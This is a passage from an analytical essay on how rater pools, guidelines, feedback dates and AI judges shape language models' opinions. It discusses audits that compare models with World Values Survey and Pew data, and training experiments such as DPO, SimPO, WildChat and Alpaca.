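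Zhang and colleagues use a scale that suits an international pool better than "liberal" does. It comes from the World Values Survey and has two dimensions. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. They had 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, choose among chatbot answers to everyday requests. The answers came from different parts of this scale. In every country people's choices varied widely, with the average near the middle.

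### Raters can only choose from the answers they see

The same researchers put those requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all of the models' answers were on the secular and individualist side, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model answered the same request four separate times, at least one answer was traditional only 15% of the time on average.

A traditional rater who gets four secular answers has to choose one. Her choice is recorded as a preference for a secular answer, though she may have made it because that answer was the shortest or the most polite. Changing the rater pool would then have little effect, even if the raters' values differed greatly. A small measured effect of the rater population could therefore mean that the answers were too similar.

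For Community Alignment, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. The researchers had changed the prompt that produced the answers, not the raters or the guidelines, so the prompt is a fourth thing to hold fixed when comparing collections.

The answers being rated can also reflect older feedback. Kirk and colleagues point out that the 21 models in PRISM had already been tuned, so some groups could not show a preference for behaviour that the models no longer produced. A participant who rated answers in December 2023 chose from a range of opinions that earlier raters and rules had already narrowed.

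### Specialists and AI judges replace the early crowds

The people who gave feedback for a 2026 model may not resemble the 19 early raters who answered OpenAI's survey. For Claude 3, Anthropic wrote that it worked with several "data work platforms", which engaged the workers who chose between answers. *Decoding Alignment* reports a similar statement for Claude 4. Such statements describe what the workers do but omit their ages, education and politics.

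Developers also pay specialists, such as programmers and doctors, to judge answers in their own fields. They almost always have degrees and are less likely to be in their early twenties, so today's human raters are probably more educated and older than earlier ones. The specialists may have little effect on a model's opinions, since they mostly judge whether code runs or a diagnosis is sound.

AI judges now do much of the rating that crowdworkers used to do. In *constitutional AI*, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, the constitution. The judge relies on its own training to interpret words such as "harmful" or "respectful", so its ratings depend on that training as well as on the written principles.

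Suppose contractors rate answers in 2023 under that year's guidelines, and a developer trains an AI judge on their ratings. In 2026 the developer uses this judge with a new constitution. The judge's labels and the written principles both date from 2026, but wherever the principles are vague, the labels depend on what the judge learned from the 2023 ratings, the guidelines the contractors followed and the text its base model was trained on.

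In the notation for the three what-if questions, the judge takes the place of the rater pool *r*, but it is itself the product of an earlier date, pool and set of guidelines:

r = J(d′, r′, g′)

If the developer replaces the old judge with a new one, all three earlier terms change together. The tuned model's answers may then look more contemporary, but it would be wrong to attribute this to newer feedback alone. The earlier raters *r′* may also have been AI judges, in which case the chain of feedback goes back further.

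An AI judge can follow an explicit rule quite well. When Zhang and colleagues told a judge based on GPT-4o which value to look for, it picked the answer that better fitted that value in 80% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the dimension. This suggests that explicit principles can strongly affect an AI judge's ratings, although recognising a value is easier than deciding whether to favour it. A developer who keeps an old judge can also rerun it under new principles, which isn't possible with the contractors of 2022.

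### Guidelines as a source of values

Some published rules imply positions on contested subjects without naming the subjects. InstructGPT's instructions for final evaluations counted as harmless "not denigrating members of certain groups, or using biased language against a particular group". The rating form also had a box for answers that denigrated "a protected class". That phrase comes from American anti-discrimination law, so a contractor in the Philippines had to apply an American idea regardless of her own views.

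Guidelines probably affected Ouyang and colleagues' model, which sometimes hedged even when a question had a fairly clear answer. They suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had learned to score hedging highly. They didn't test this by retraining without the instruction. If they were right, a similar instruction could move a model's answers on opinion questions towards "it depends", even with the same raters.

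The researchers also revised the instructions during the project, both to clear up confusion and because they were still working out what they wanted to measure. Contractors had to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same group of people could therefore rank the same two answers differently at the two stages.

Anthropic's early collection had much looser rules. Its workers mostly decided for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, though the researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful". The workers' choices agreed with those of Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time. A population effect should be easier to find in data like this than in InstructGPT's, because the workers' own judgment counted for more.

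The best-documented recent change to rater guidelines is Apple's. In September 2025, MobileSyrup (2025) and other outlets covered a Politico investigation into the guidelines for people who rated answers from Apple's models. The raters worked for a contractor, Transperfect, about 200 of them in Barcelona. Politico compared the guidelines in use from 2024 to early 2025 with a version from March 2025. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the March version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It also added diversity policies, vaccines, elections and several territorial disputes to the list of sensitive topics, which already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights.

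Apple called the claim that it had shifted its policy "completely false", but did not deny the specific edits. Transperfect's co-chief executive said the firm had received more than 70 updates to its guidelines in a year and none had changed policy. Even if he is right, the updates came more than once a week on average, so a researcher who compares ratings from January and June can't assume that the raters followed the same instructions.

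If Politico's account is accurate, the rules also changed within months while the contractor stayed the same. Public opinion could hardly have moved more than a point in that time. Any large difference in the ratings would therefore more likely have come from the new rules, unless the contractor also replaced many of its workers. These reports do not compare ratings from before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

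Governments can press for such changes too. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy from companies whose chatbots display partisan bias. The order gives diversity programmes, critical race theory and "transgenderism" as examples of such bias. Companies that want federal contracts now have a reason to revise their rules, though the order is not evidence that any have. An outsider who saw only the models might mistake such a revision for a change in public attitudes.

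### The feedback covers only a few years

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which appeared in September 2020, is among the first large collections of human preferences for a language model. The most recent date in the table is about five and a half years later, on 7 February 2026, when Termignon and colleagues counted compar:IA's votes. Counting from a smaller OpenAI project in 2019 would add only a year or so.

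If public opinion moves by 1 point a year, the date of the feedback can account for a difference of only about 5 points between the first collection and the last. The difference would be 13 points for opinion on marijuana if it moved as fast as it did from 2006 to 2018, and about a third of a point for opinion on working wives, which has almost stopped changing. These figures assume that the raters are the same kind of people, work under the same rules, and follow the public trend.

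Most comparisons would cover a much shorter period. The InstructGPT and Anthropic papers came out a month apart. The two waves of Community Alignment are about five months apart, so a change of 1 point a year would amount to less than half a point between them. Even with PRISM's 1,500 participants, the typical chance error on an evenly split question is about 1.3 points, which is more than a year of change at that rate.

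A large difference between two models that received feedback a year or two apart is unlikely to be a period effect. A period effect could be larger between a base model's training text and the feedback, because that gap is much longer.

Yearly trends are slow, but sudden events can quickly change which subjects the feedback covers. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, and because they took part in late 2023, some talked to the models about Christmas and others about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Feedback collected the previous summer would have covered some different subjects, even if nobody's values had changed in between.

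### Why the date, the pool and the rules changed together

A developer usually collects new feedback because the old feedback no longer suits its needs. By then it often has a new model, a different supplier of workers and some experience of which instructions failed. It has little commercial reason to hire the same mix of people again, with instructions it considers poor, so that a researcher can compare feedback from different dates.

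The pool of raters can also change within a single project. Anthropic's researchers warned that they had not kept their mix of workers fixed, and that the quality of the work probably improved over time. For about five weeks they also updated the models roughly once a week, so later raters saw different answers from earlier ones.

Comparing collections from nearly the same date doesn't solve the problem either. The InstructGPT and Anthropic projects differed in where the raters lived, how the researchers selected them and how much guidance they received. Any disagreement between the two sets of ratings could come from who the raters were or from the guidance they received.

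compar:IA might seem to avoid most of these difficulties, because the same website has collected votes since 2024 without telling users what a good answer is. Its visitors, however, are changing. PIX, a national platform for digital skills, has added the site to its course on AI, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it through that course in 2026. If votes in 2026 favour more contemporary opinions than votes in 2025 did, the reason may be a change in French attitudes or the arrival of a great many students. The site does not record anyone's age, so its data can't tell us which.

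## Audits that compare released models with dated surveys

Outsiders can put survey questions to a released model even when its developer keeps the raters' ages and politics private. They can compare the model's answers with those of survey respondents whose age, education and politics are recorded. If the survey has run more than once, they can also check which year's responses the model's answers match best.

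### How an audit scores a model

Many later audits use a method from Santurkar and colleagues, who gave each model a multiple-choice question with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter as the next word. Models supply these probabilities as logarithms. In one example, about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, a tuned model's values were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount" and below −13 for the other two options. Converting these values back to probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives the model's *opinion distribution*, which here is 55%, 45% and almost nothing for the rest. The researchers left out the option to refuse and compared refusals separately.

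Suppose that 40% of survey respondents chose "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all" (invented figures). A good measure of distance should treat "a great deal" as closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". The *Wasserstein distance* does this by measuring how many answers would have to move, and how many steps each, to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered options we can calculate it from running totals:

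| | First option | First two | First three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Survey | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Gap | 15 points | 30 points | 10 points |

The gaps add up to 55 points, so the distance is 0.55. With four options it can't exceed 3, because the longest possible move is three steps. The alignment score for the question is

score = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

which here is 1 − 0.55 ÷ 3, or 0.82. The researchers then averaged this score over all questions.

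The score measures the size of the gap between a model's answers and public opinion, but not its direction. If 60% of the public supports a policy, a model whose answers are 50% in favor and one whose answers are 70% in favor both score 0.90, although one may be behind the trend and the other ahead of it. Measuring a value shift therefore requires the answers as well as the scores.

### The early comparison of base and tuned models

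Santurkar and colleagues took questions from 15 Pew polls and tested models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Both companies' base models gave answers closest to those of moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. The shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people appeared only in OpenAI's tuned models, while AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models.

That exception is evidence that recency is not the whole explanation. Both companies had released their tuned models by early 2023, so their feedback presumably dates from about the same years, yet only one company's models shifted. AI21 may simply have used less feedback, or a different type.

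OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-003 matched the American public's opinions less closely than the base model davinci did. All 60 demographic groups were closer to the public than any of the models were. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. If feedback had merely brought the models up to date, we would expect tuning to improve the match with recent polls.

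### How sharpening distorts the scores

The worse match may have little to do with whose opinions the model learned, because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Suppose the public supports a policy by 60% to 40%. A model that splits evenly between the two answers scores 0.90, while one that puts 99% on the majority answer scores only 0.61.

Sharpening can also create an apparent political lean. In another invented example, 60% of the public, 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives support a policy:

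| Model's support | Score with the public | Score with liberals | Score with conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The model is equally similar to liberals and conservatives when it gives the public's majority answer 60% of the time, but it looks liberal when it gives that same answer 99% of the time. If the public's majority were on the conservative side, sharpening would make the model look conservative. This could partly explain why text-davinci-003 matched conservatives on religion while matching liberals overall.

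Santurkar and colleagues partly checked for this by also sharpening the groups' distributions. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of both liberals and moderates. But the majority of moderates often agrees with the majority of the public, so the result could come from a model with liberal opinions or from one with exaggerated average opinions.

### Newer audits of reward models and matched pairs

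Reward models learn directly from preference data, so any lean among the raters should be easier to find in them than in the finished assistant. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven open reward models score every answer to 493 of the Pew questions and converted the scores into probabilities. The models agreed most with people from the American South with less formal education. Agreement was also relatively high with people whose incomes were below $30,000 and relatively low with people who held more extreme political views. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from educated, liberal raters.

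The conversion into probabilities may explain some of the result. If a reward model gives every option on a question about the same score, the conversion produces a nearly even split. An even split scores 0.95 against a group divided 55 to 45 but only 0.70 against a group divided 80 to 20, whatever the question is about. More divided groups will therefore look better represented. The same problem affects base models whose answers are close to guesses.

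The finding also can't be a value shift, because a reward model has no base model with opinions to compare it with. But it is a reason not to assume preference data always favours graduates.

Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, compared base and tuned versions of the same open models, including Llama 3 and Mistral. In one study they gave the models the characteristics of 1,322 Americans who had each listed four words for typical Democrats and four for typical Republicans. The base models' words were more negative than the people's. Tuning overcorrected this bias, making the models' words less negative than the people's. It also moved the models further from the human answers in how extreme the words were.

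Both the people and the base models used more negative words about Republicans than about Democrats, and tuning greatly reduced this difference. Liberal raters would presumably have kept or widened it, whereas a rule against harsh descriptions of any group would reduce it. The guideline explanation therefore fits better here, but this is an inference, because the researchers did not vary the rules or the raters. They also asked the models to answer as a particular person, and the models' own opinions may differ.

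### Which year the answers match

The World Values Survey has repeated many of its questions in dozens of countries since 1981. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three rounds of the survey, which they date to 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022. On 75 questions common to all three rounds, both models matched the latest round best.

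Liu and colleagues suggest that the feedback may have come from contemporary raters, which is the period explanation, and that the internet holds more text from recent years. Testing base models could help distinguish these explanations, because base models should already match the latest survey round if the text is responsible, but the study tested only tuned models.

The choice of countries also favoured the latest round. The researchers kept a country only if a model matched its 2017–2022 answers about as well as the worldwide average did. Models did worse than that in most countries, so the filter mainly removed countries where the models matched the latest round poorly.

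Two larger studies found that models expressed older opinions. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) used surveys from 40 countries, covering 134 combinations of country and survey round. They asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to estimate a population's answers to ten questions. They used the answers to place each country on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to "self-expression", which covers tolerance, gender equality and participation. When the prompt named a country but no year, the survey closest to the model's estimate was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, depending on the model.

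In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. Each pair contains one country's answers to the same question in an older and a newer year. When the prompt didn't specify a year, the six models' answers most closely matched the newest available survey in only 46% to 48% of cases.

The average lag probably overstates how dated the models are, because the survey that best matches a model's estimates can be older than the latest one but never newer. Suppose a country has surveys from 2006, 2012 and 2018, and a model's estimates err equally often in both directions. An error towards older opinions can count as a lag of 6 or 12 years, while an error towards newer ones counts as zero. The average lag is then positive even though the model is not behind on balance. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that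 tuned models are consistently up to date.

Three of the four models placed countries higher on self-expression than the latest survey did, by 0.04 units for Claude, 0.09 for GPT and 0.12 for Qwen, on a scale where countries range from about −0.7 to 0.7. This could reflect a liberal lean in the models or real change since the survey. Daryani and colleagues classed countries as stable if they moved less than 0.13 units in a decade. A country moving at that pace, entirely towards self-expression, would take about three years to move as far as Claude's excess and nine to move as far as Qwen's. The latest surveys ended by 2023, so elapsed time could plausibly explain Claude's figure but less easily Qwen's. On the other scale, Claude, GPT and Gemini placed countries slightly too close to the traditional end.

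Naming a year made little difference. Saha and colleagues asked the models about both years in each pair, and where opinion had moved noticeably, both estimates were closer to the same one of the two surveys in 80% to 87% of pairs. In the ten countries where opinion had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced a median of only 45% to 68% of the change. Asking a tuned model to answer as people did in 1990 is therefore a poor substitute for training one on feedback from 1990.

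### What people think and what the model answers

These three studies measure what models can report about the public. Liu and colleagues told the models to answer from their "understanding of how humans may respond", and the other two teams asked about the people of a country. A model might correctly estimate that most people in a country oppose divorce and still defend divorce when a user asks for its view. Only the answer it gives by default, without being told to describe or imitate anyone, can be part of a value shift.

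| Audit | What the researchers asked for | Base models included | Several survey years compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | The model's own choice | Yes | No |
| Elle | A score for each answer | No | No |
| Lyman and colleagues | An answer in the role of a given person | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | An estimate of how people respond | No | Yes |
| Daryani and colleagues | An estimate for a country | No | Yes |
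| Saha and colleagues | An estimate for a country | No | Yes |

A study of value shifts over time needs default answers, base models and repeated surveys, and none of the six audits combines all three.

In the three studies with several survey years, the models wrote out the percentage of people who would choose each option, because earlier research had found that this method matched human opinion better than next-word probabilities. It avoids much of the sharpening by changing the question. A model that writes "60% agree, 40% disagree" has estimated how divided people are, but the researcher still doesn't know which answer the model itself would give.

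Default answers are hard to compare between base and tuned models. A base model predicts how a document continues, and many different people could have written that document, whereas a tuned model answers as one assistant. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from this change of role, even if training taught the model nothing new about the subject.

### Objections to polling a model

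Critics often complain that a model may favour an option because of its position in the list. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in other orders and got similar overall results. Liu and colleagues also shuffled the options, and for every model the countries' new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.966 or higher.

The high correlation doesn't fully answer the complaint. It means that countries with high scores still had high scores after shuffling, but all the scores could have risen or fallen together, and answers to individual questions could have changed a lot. A study of value shifts needs accurate levels on individual questions, and the base and tuned models may favour different answer positions. The usual solution is to ask each question in both orders and average the results. If a base model would otherwise give 55% to "approve" but adds 10 points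 to whichever option comes first, it gives "approve" 65% in one order and 45% in the other, which average to the correct 55%.

Forcing a choice is a more serious problem. Users seldom give a chatbot four lettered options, and a model that picks "approve" in a test might decline to take a side in conversation. The models that Santurkar and colleagues tested rarely refused multiple-choice questions, with rates as low as 1% to 2%. When Lyman and colleagues had models complete a sentence giving an opinion about a social group, the base models refused about 2% of the time and the tuned models up to ten times as often. But refusals were below 0.1% in the task with four words about each party, so refusal rates depend heavily on the task even in free text.

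Multiple-choice questions make a model's answers easier to compare with those of survey respondents, who choose from the same options, than essays would. Santurkar and colleagues call it an open question whether their results carry over to free text, though they cite studies that found a liberal lean in other settings. Researchers can use both formats and report refusals as a separate outcome. If a tuned model picks the same side as its base model when it has to choose but declines to answer in conversation, the developer has probably trained it to be cautious, perhaps without changing which side it favours.

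The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the format. When Lyman and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same unfinished sentence, about two thirds of the tuned models' answers contained remarks made as an AI assistant, compared with under 1% for the base models. Telling the tuned models not to editorialise or respond as an assistant reduced this share to about a quarter. The same prompt can therefore be a different task for each kind of model, but changing the prompt for one of them adds another possible cause of any difference in their answers.

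Researchers can't remove this problem completely, but they can measure it by asking each question in several ways. If a tuned model's support for a policy is 20 points above its base model's, and rewording the question moves either answer by 5 points, the value shift is probably real. If rewording moves the answers by 25 points, the audit hasn't established a value shift.

### Why successive versions don't isolate the date

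Liu and colleagues' results include three generations of OpenAI models. The match with German answers from the latest survey rose from 0.80 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.88 for GPT-5. For China, the scores were 0.78, 0.82 and 0.83. Newer feedback could have given the later models newer opinions, but comparing releases is not enough to establish that.

In the same study, larger Qwen2.5 models generally matched the survey better than smaller ones of the same generation. Estimating how people answer is partly a skill, so newer models may match the survey better just because they are better at estimating.

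An audit of default answers would avoid that problem but not the others. The difference between two versions is

A(B₂, d₂, r₂, g₂) − A(B₁, d₁, r₁, g₁)

where B now stands for the base model that each version started from. Developers tend to change the date, the raters and the guidelines together, and here the base model may be new as well. The amount of sharpening can change too. Among the OpenAI models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, text-davinci-003 was unusual in how completely it settled on the majority views of liberals and moderates.

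A conservative shift would be no easier to interpret. If a new version supports same-sex marriage less than the previous one, the cause could be more recent feedback from the same kinds of people, since Republican support has fallen since 2022. The developer might also have hired less liberal raters, or rewritten its rules after the federal order of July 2025 against partisan chatbots. Repeated audits can show that a model's opinions changed and roughly when, which helps a researcher decide what to ask the developer. But the researcher can't determine the cause unless the developer says what else changed.

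### The overshoot test

If feedback only brings a model up to date, its opinions should move towards the public's current position and stop there. Suppose support for a policy is 40% in a base model, 55% among the public when the feedback is given, and 75% among young, educated liberals. Raters who resemble the public would pull the tuned model towards 55%. Recency alone can't explain a tuned model at 70%, because that is higher than the public's current level of support.

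The test works in only one direction, because a tuned model at 50% might have learned from representative raters or learned a little from very liberal ones. A small overshoot may also disappear when the researcher switches from the General Social Survey to Gallup.

Sharpening is the main threat to the test. We can model it by raising each option's share to a power *k* and rescaling:

sharpened share = pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

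With *k* = 10, support of 60% becomes 98%. A model tuned by representative raters could therefore favor a majority view far more strongly than the public does, without any extra influence from liberals. Sharpening is enough to explain text-davinci-003's near-unanimous approval of Joe Biden if a narrow majority of the public approved of him when the feedback was given. If only a minority did, something else must have moved the model toward approval.

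This suggests a remedy. On a question with two options, sharpening pushes an answer away from 50% but never across it. A researcher can therefore choose questions on which the current public majority disagrees with the majority of young, educated liberals. Suppose 40% of the public supports a policy and 65% of the group does:

| Rater pool | Support in the pool | After sharpening (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
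| Resembles the public | 40% | 2% |
| Half public, half group | 52.5% | 73% |
| Entirely from the group | 65% | Over 99% |

Recent feedback from representative raters now predicts near-certain opposition, while feedback from a pool drawn from the group predicts near-certain support. If the other raters resemble the public, the prediction switches to support once the group makes up more than 40% of the pool, so a smaller liberal lean could go unnoticed.

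The number of answer options also matters, because with more than two, sharpening can reverse the majority. If 35% of people strongly agree, 5% agree, 30% disagree and 30% strongly disagree, then 60% are on the disagreeing side, but a fully sharpened model would answer "strongly agree" because that is the most common single answer.

The base model must also start below 50%. Its training text may come disproportionately from educated writers, so it might already show 55% support when public support is 40%. Sharpening alone would then produce strong support, and the researcher would wrongly attribute it to the raters.

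A question that distinguishes the two accounts can stop doing so when public opinion shifts. A question about same-sex marriage would have worked well in 2005, but most of the public is now in favour, so both accounts predict the same answer.

If the tuned model clearly sides with the group, representative raters working without relevant rules are an unlikely cause, but a written guideline might have produced the same answer whoever the raters were. Questions on which a developer is unlikely to have a rule, perhaps on trade or local planning, would make this less likely. Questions on which the public has been moving away from the group's view would also better distinguish the effect of recent feedback from that of a liberal rater pool.

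Sharpening also makes real period effects hard to detect. Among the pairs in which Saha and colleagues found that opinion had shifted, 68.2% had the same most common answer in both years. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but it was still the most common answer. A fully sharpened model would output "very bad" after feedback from either year, so an auditor would find no period effect despite the 31-point drop. Such a model can clearly reflect the date of its feedback only on questions where the most common answer has changed.

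### Whether published data allow the test

The survey data for the test are already available. The Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues used contain each person's answers and characteristics, with a weight to correct for uneven sampling. A researcher can therefore calculate the answers of young, liberal graduates directly, without adding up separate gaps for age, politics and education. The alignment scores in the published audits can't replace this calculation, because they are averages over many questions and don't show which side a model took on each.

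The group will be small in any one poll. If 4% of a poll's 5,000 respondents fit the description, the group has 200 people, and the standard error on a figure of 65% is about 3.4 points. A question with 65% support in the group is safe to use, but one with 52% is not.

The researcher could use open model pairs like those of Lyman and colleagues, for which both the base and tuned versions are available. Both models in each pair would answer the selected questions in several wordings and with the options in both orders. The researcher would then report how often the tuned model's answer matches the group's on questions where its base model's answer matched the public's.

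The survey dates limit which models this comparison can cover. The Pew polls predate the 2023 study, so they are a reasonable guide to public opinion when the developers of early tuned models collected their feedback. Auditing a model tuned in 2026 requires newer polls with the same questions, because the majority view on some of them may have changed since.

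## Training experiments that change the raters or the feedback

Researchers who tune models themselves can change one part of the feedback at a time. They can change only the raters and keep the date and instructions fixed, or keep the same judge and change the principles it follows. An auditor can't do this because they get finished models.

### Separate models for separate groups of raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, changed the raters. Between September 2024 and January 2025 they recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The answers came from one set of 1,761 on gender-related subjects, and all raters read the same definitions. "Emotional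 awareness", for instance, meant recognising the user's emotions and taking them into account.

The answers covered an unusually wide range. A model without safety training wrote them, sometimes with no special instruction and sometimes in the role of a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. Traditional raters could therefore choose traditional answers, which ordinary collections often don't include.

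The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to tune one model on liberals' ratings and another on conservatives' ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from each side. They did the same for women and men, and for White and Black raters. They repeated all of this with seven open models and pooled the results.

| Models compared | Quality measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal raters minus conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +5.0 points |
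| Female raters minus male raters | Toxicity | −3.4 points |
| White raters minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +4.7 points |

These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives 4.9, 3.5 and 4.6. For emotional awareness, each answer is scored as aware or not, so a difference of 5.0 points means five more answers in every hundred count as aware.

The date, the material and the definitions stayed the same, so these differences are close to population effects. Other characteristics of the raters could still contribute, because the researchers equalised the number of ratings but describe no other matching. For example, if more of the Black raters than of the White raters lived in the United States, part of the difference between those groups could be due to country of residence.

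The experiment did not measure opinions on public issues. A model can answer a distressed user warmly whether it favours or opposes immigration, so the five points can't be read as a five-point shift in values. The experiment also did not test the effect of date, because the researchers collected ratings before and after the American presidential election of November 2024 but did not compare the two sets. They started from models that other developers had already tuned, so the experiment doesn't cover the whole step from a base model to an assistant.

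The scoring may also favor one group. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers, and it agreed with human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50. Random mistakes would only make the differences look smaller. But if GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness by a standard closer to the liberals', a model tuned on liberals' ratings will score higher, even if the model tuned on conservatives' ratings is just as aware by conservatives' standards.

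### What the raters disagreed about

Ali and colleagues also analyzed the ratings themselves, using a regression that included country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. Conservatives rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, with 27% greater odds of giving a higher rating. Yet the models tuned on conservatives' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. These results are compatible because DPO learns from which of two answers is rated higher, so a lenient rater who adds a point to every answer still picks the same winners. We therefore can't use the gap between two groups' average ratings to predict how far apart their models will be.

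Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating and 21% lower odds for stereotypical bias, but raters' politics made no detectable difference to either rating. The lack of a political difference is some evidence against the idea that liberal raters taught models to object to remarks about a woman's place, since one would expect liberals and conservatives to disagree about such remarks when rating material about gender. But the question was only whether an answer contained a stereotype, and a conservative rater may recognise a stereotype and still agree with it.

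The two political differences that appeared are not very secure. Their p-values were 0.006 and 0.01, but the regressions tested 70 differences between groups, and chance alone would produce about one p-value that low.

Age had no consistent effect on toxicity or emotional awareness, so the researchers did not train separate models for younger and older raters. People aged 51 to 60 found the answers less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did. This was the only clear age difference, and it did not appear among people over 60. Only 46 raters were over 60, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the oldest and youngest raters. Still, it does not support the "young" part of "young, educated and liberal".

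Raters within each group disagreed a great deal. On 85% of the answers, at least two raters chose different points on the five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. For toxicity, it was 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, and between 0.35 and 0.44 in the other groups. Replacing one liberal with another could change a rating as much as replacing a liberal with a conservative.

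The makeup of the pool is also evidence of who rates answers. The researchers aimed for a balance of ages and political views, but 54% of participants called themselves liberal or rather liberal, and 19% conservative or rather conservative. About 44% were aged 18 to 30. A developer who recruited from the same platform without any targets might well get a pool at least as young and liberal.

How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than the raters' gender. Tuning on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using only the majority verdict on each answer lowered it by 0.158, and keeping only answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039, no doubt partly because that left fewer examples. The difference of 0.084 between the first two methods is more than twice the gap between female and male raters. If a developer changed how ratings were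 combined between two versions of a model, the effect could be mistaken for that of a new rater pool.

### Example answers and the models that wrote them

Ali and colleagues changed the feedback only in preference optimization. Bhatia and colleagues also tracked models through supervised fine-tuning and measured their positions on public issues. They drew 550 questions from subjects that PRISM's participants had raised with chatbots, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each model wrote five free-text answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities.

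If a model's five answers to one question about immigration have support probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, its support on that question is their average, 0.6. Its support on the topic is the average over 50 such questions. This measure avoids the forced choice of a survey question but relies on another model to classify the answers. The classifications seem sound, since two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with 92% of the classifications.

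The team fine-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen-3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two popular collections of example answers. WildChat contains real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from a small set of human-written examples.

The same base model took different positions depending on which collection it was trained on. On immigration, training on WildChat made the smallest Llama-3 model's answers 38 points more neutral, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca changed neutrality by only 1 point and raised support by 15 points. These shifts match the answers in the collections, as 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive.

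Nobody chose either collection for its politics. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies in its conversations and usually answers cautiously. They attribute Alpaca's supportive answers to the tendency of machine-written examples to be agreeable. A model that learns to agree with whatever it is asked about will sound favourable to immigration, but it might sound equally favourable to something a liberal rater dislikes.

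In both collections, another model wrote the example answers, so the people who influenced the new model's positions were the raters and rule-writers behind the older one. Santurkar and colleagues found text-davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca's answers, closer to liberals than to conservatives. A developer who fine-tunes a 2026 base model on Alpaca passes on whatever text-davinci-003 had learned by early 2023, without any input from 2026 raters.

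When a model is tuned on example answers from an older model, the date and rater pool that matter are the older model's, as with an AI judge. A researcher who found no difference between the effects of two new rater pools might only have shown that the example answers had already determined how contemporary the model sounds. Two tuned models from the same month can also differ by tens of points because their developers copied different assistants, and an outsider might wrongly attribute the difference to the raters.

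The comparison of WildChat with Alpaca shows that example answers can change a model's positions substantially, but not which feature of the answers causes the change. The two collections also differ in size, user requests and the tasks they cover, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the older models' values either.

### How far preferences can move a model

After fine-tuning, Bhatia and colleagues applied three methods of preference optimization. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, penalizes changes from the fine-tuned model. DPO also compares the model with its fine-tuned version, but SimPO does not. The table gives the change in support, in points, after training on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored by an AI judge.

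| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

The researchers describe these changes as minimal to none. That seems fair for DPO's effect on support, but hard to accept for a shift of 27 points, since public opinion would take decades to move that far on most questions. Fine-tuning does set most values compared with the later stage in these experiments, but that doesn't mean the later stage is harmless.

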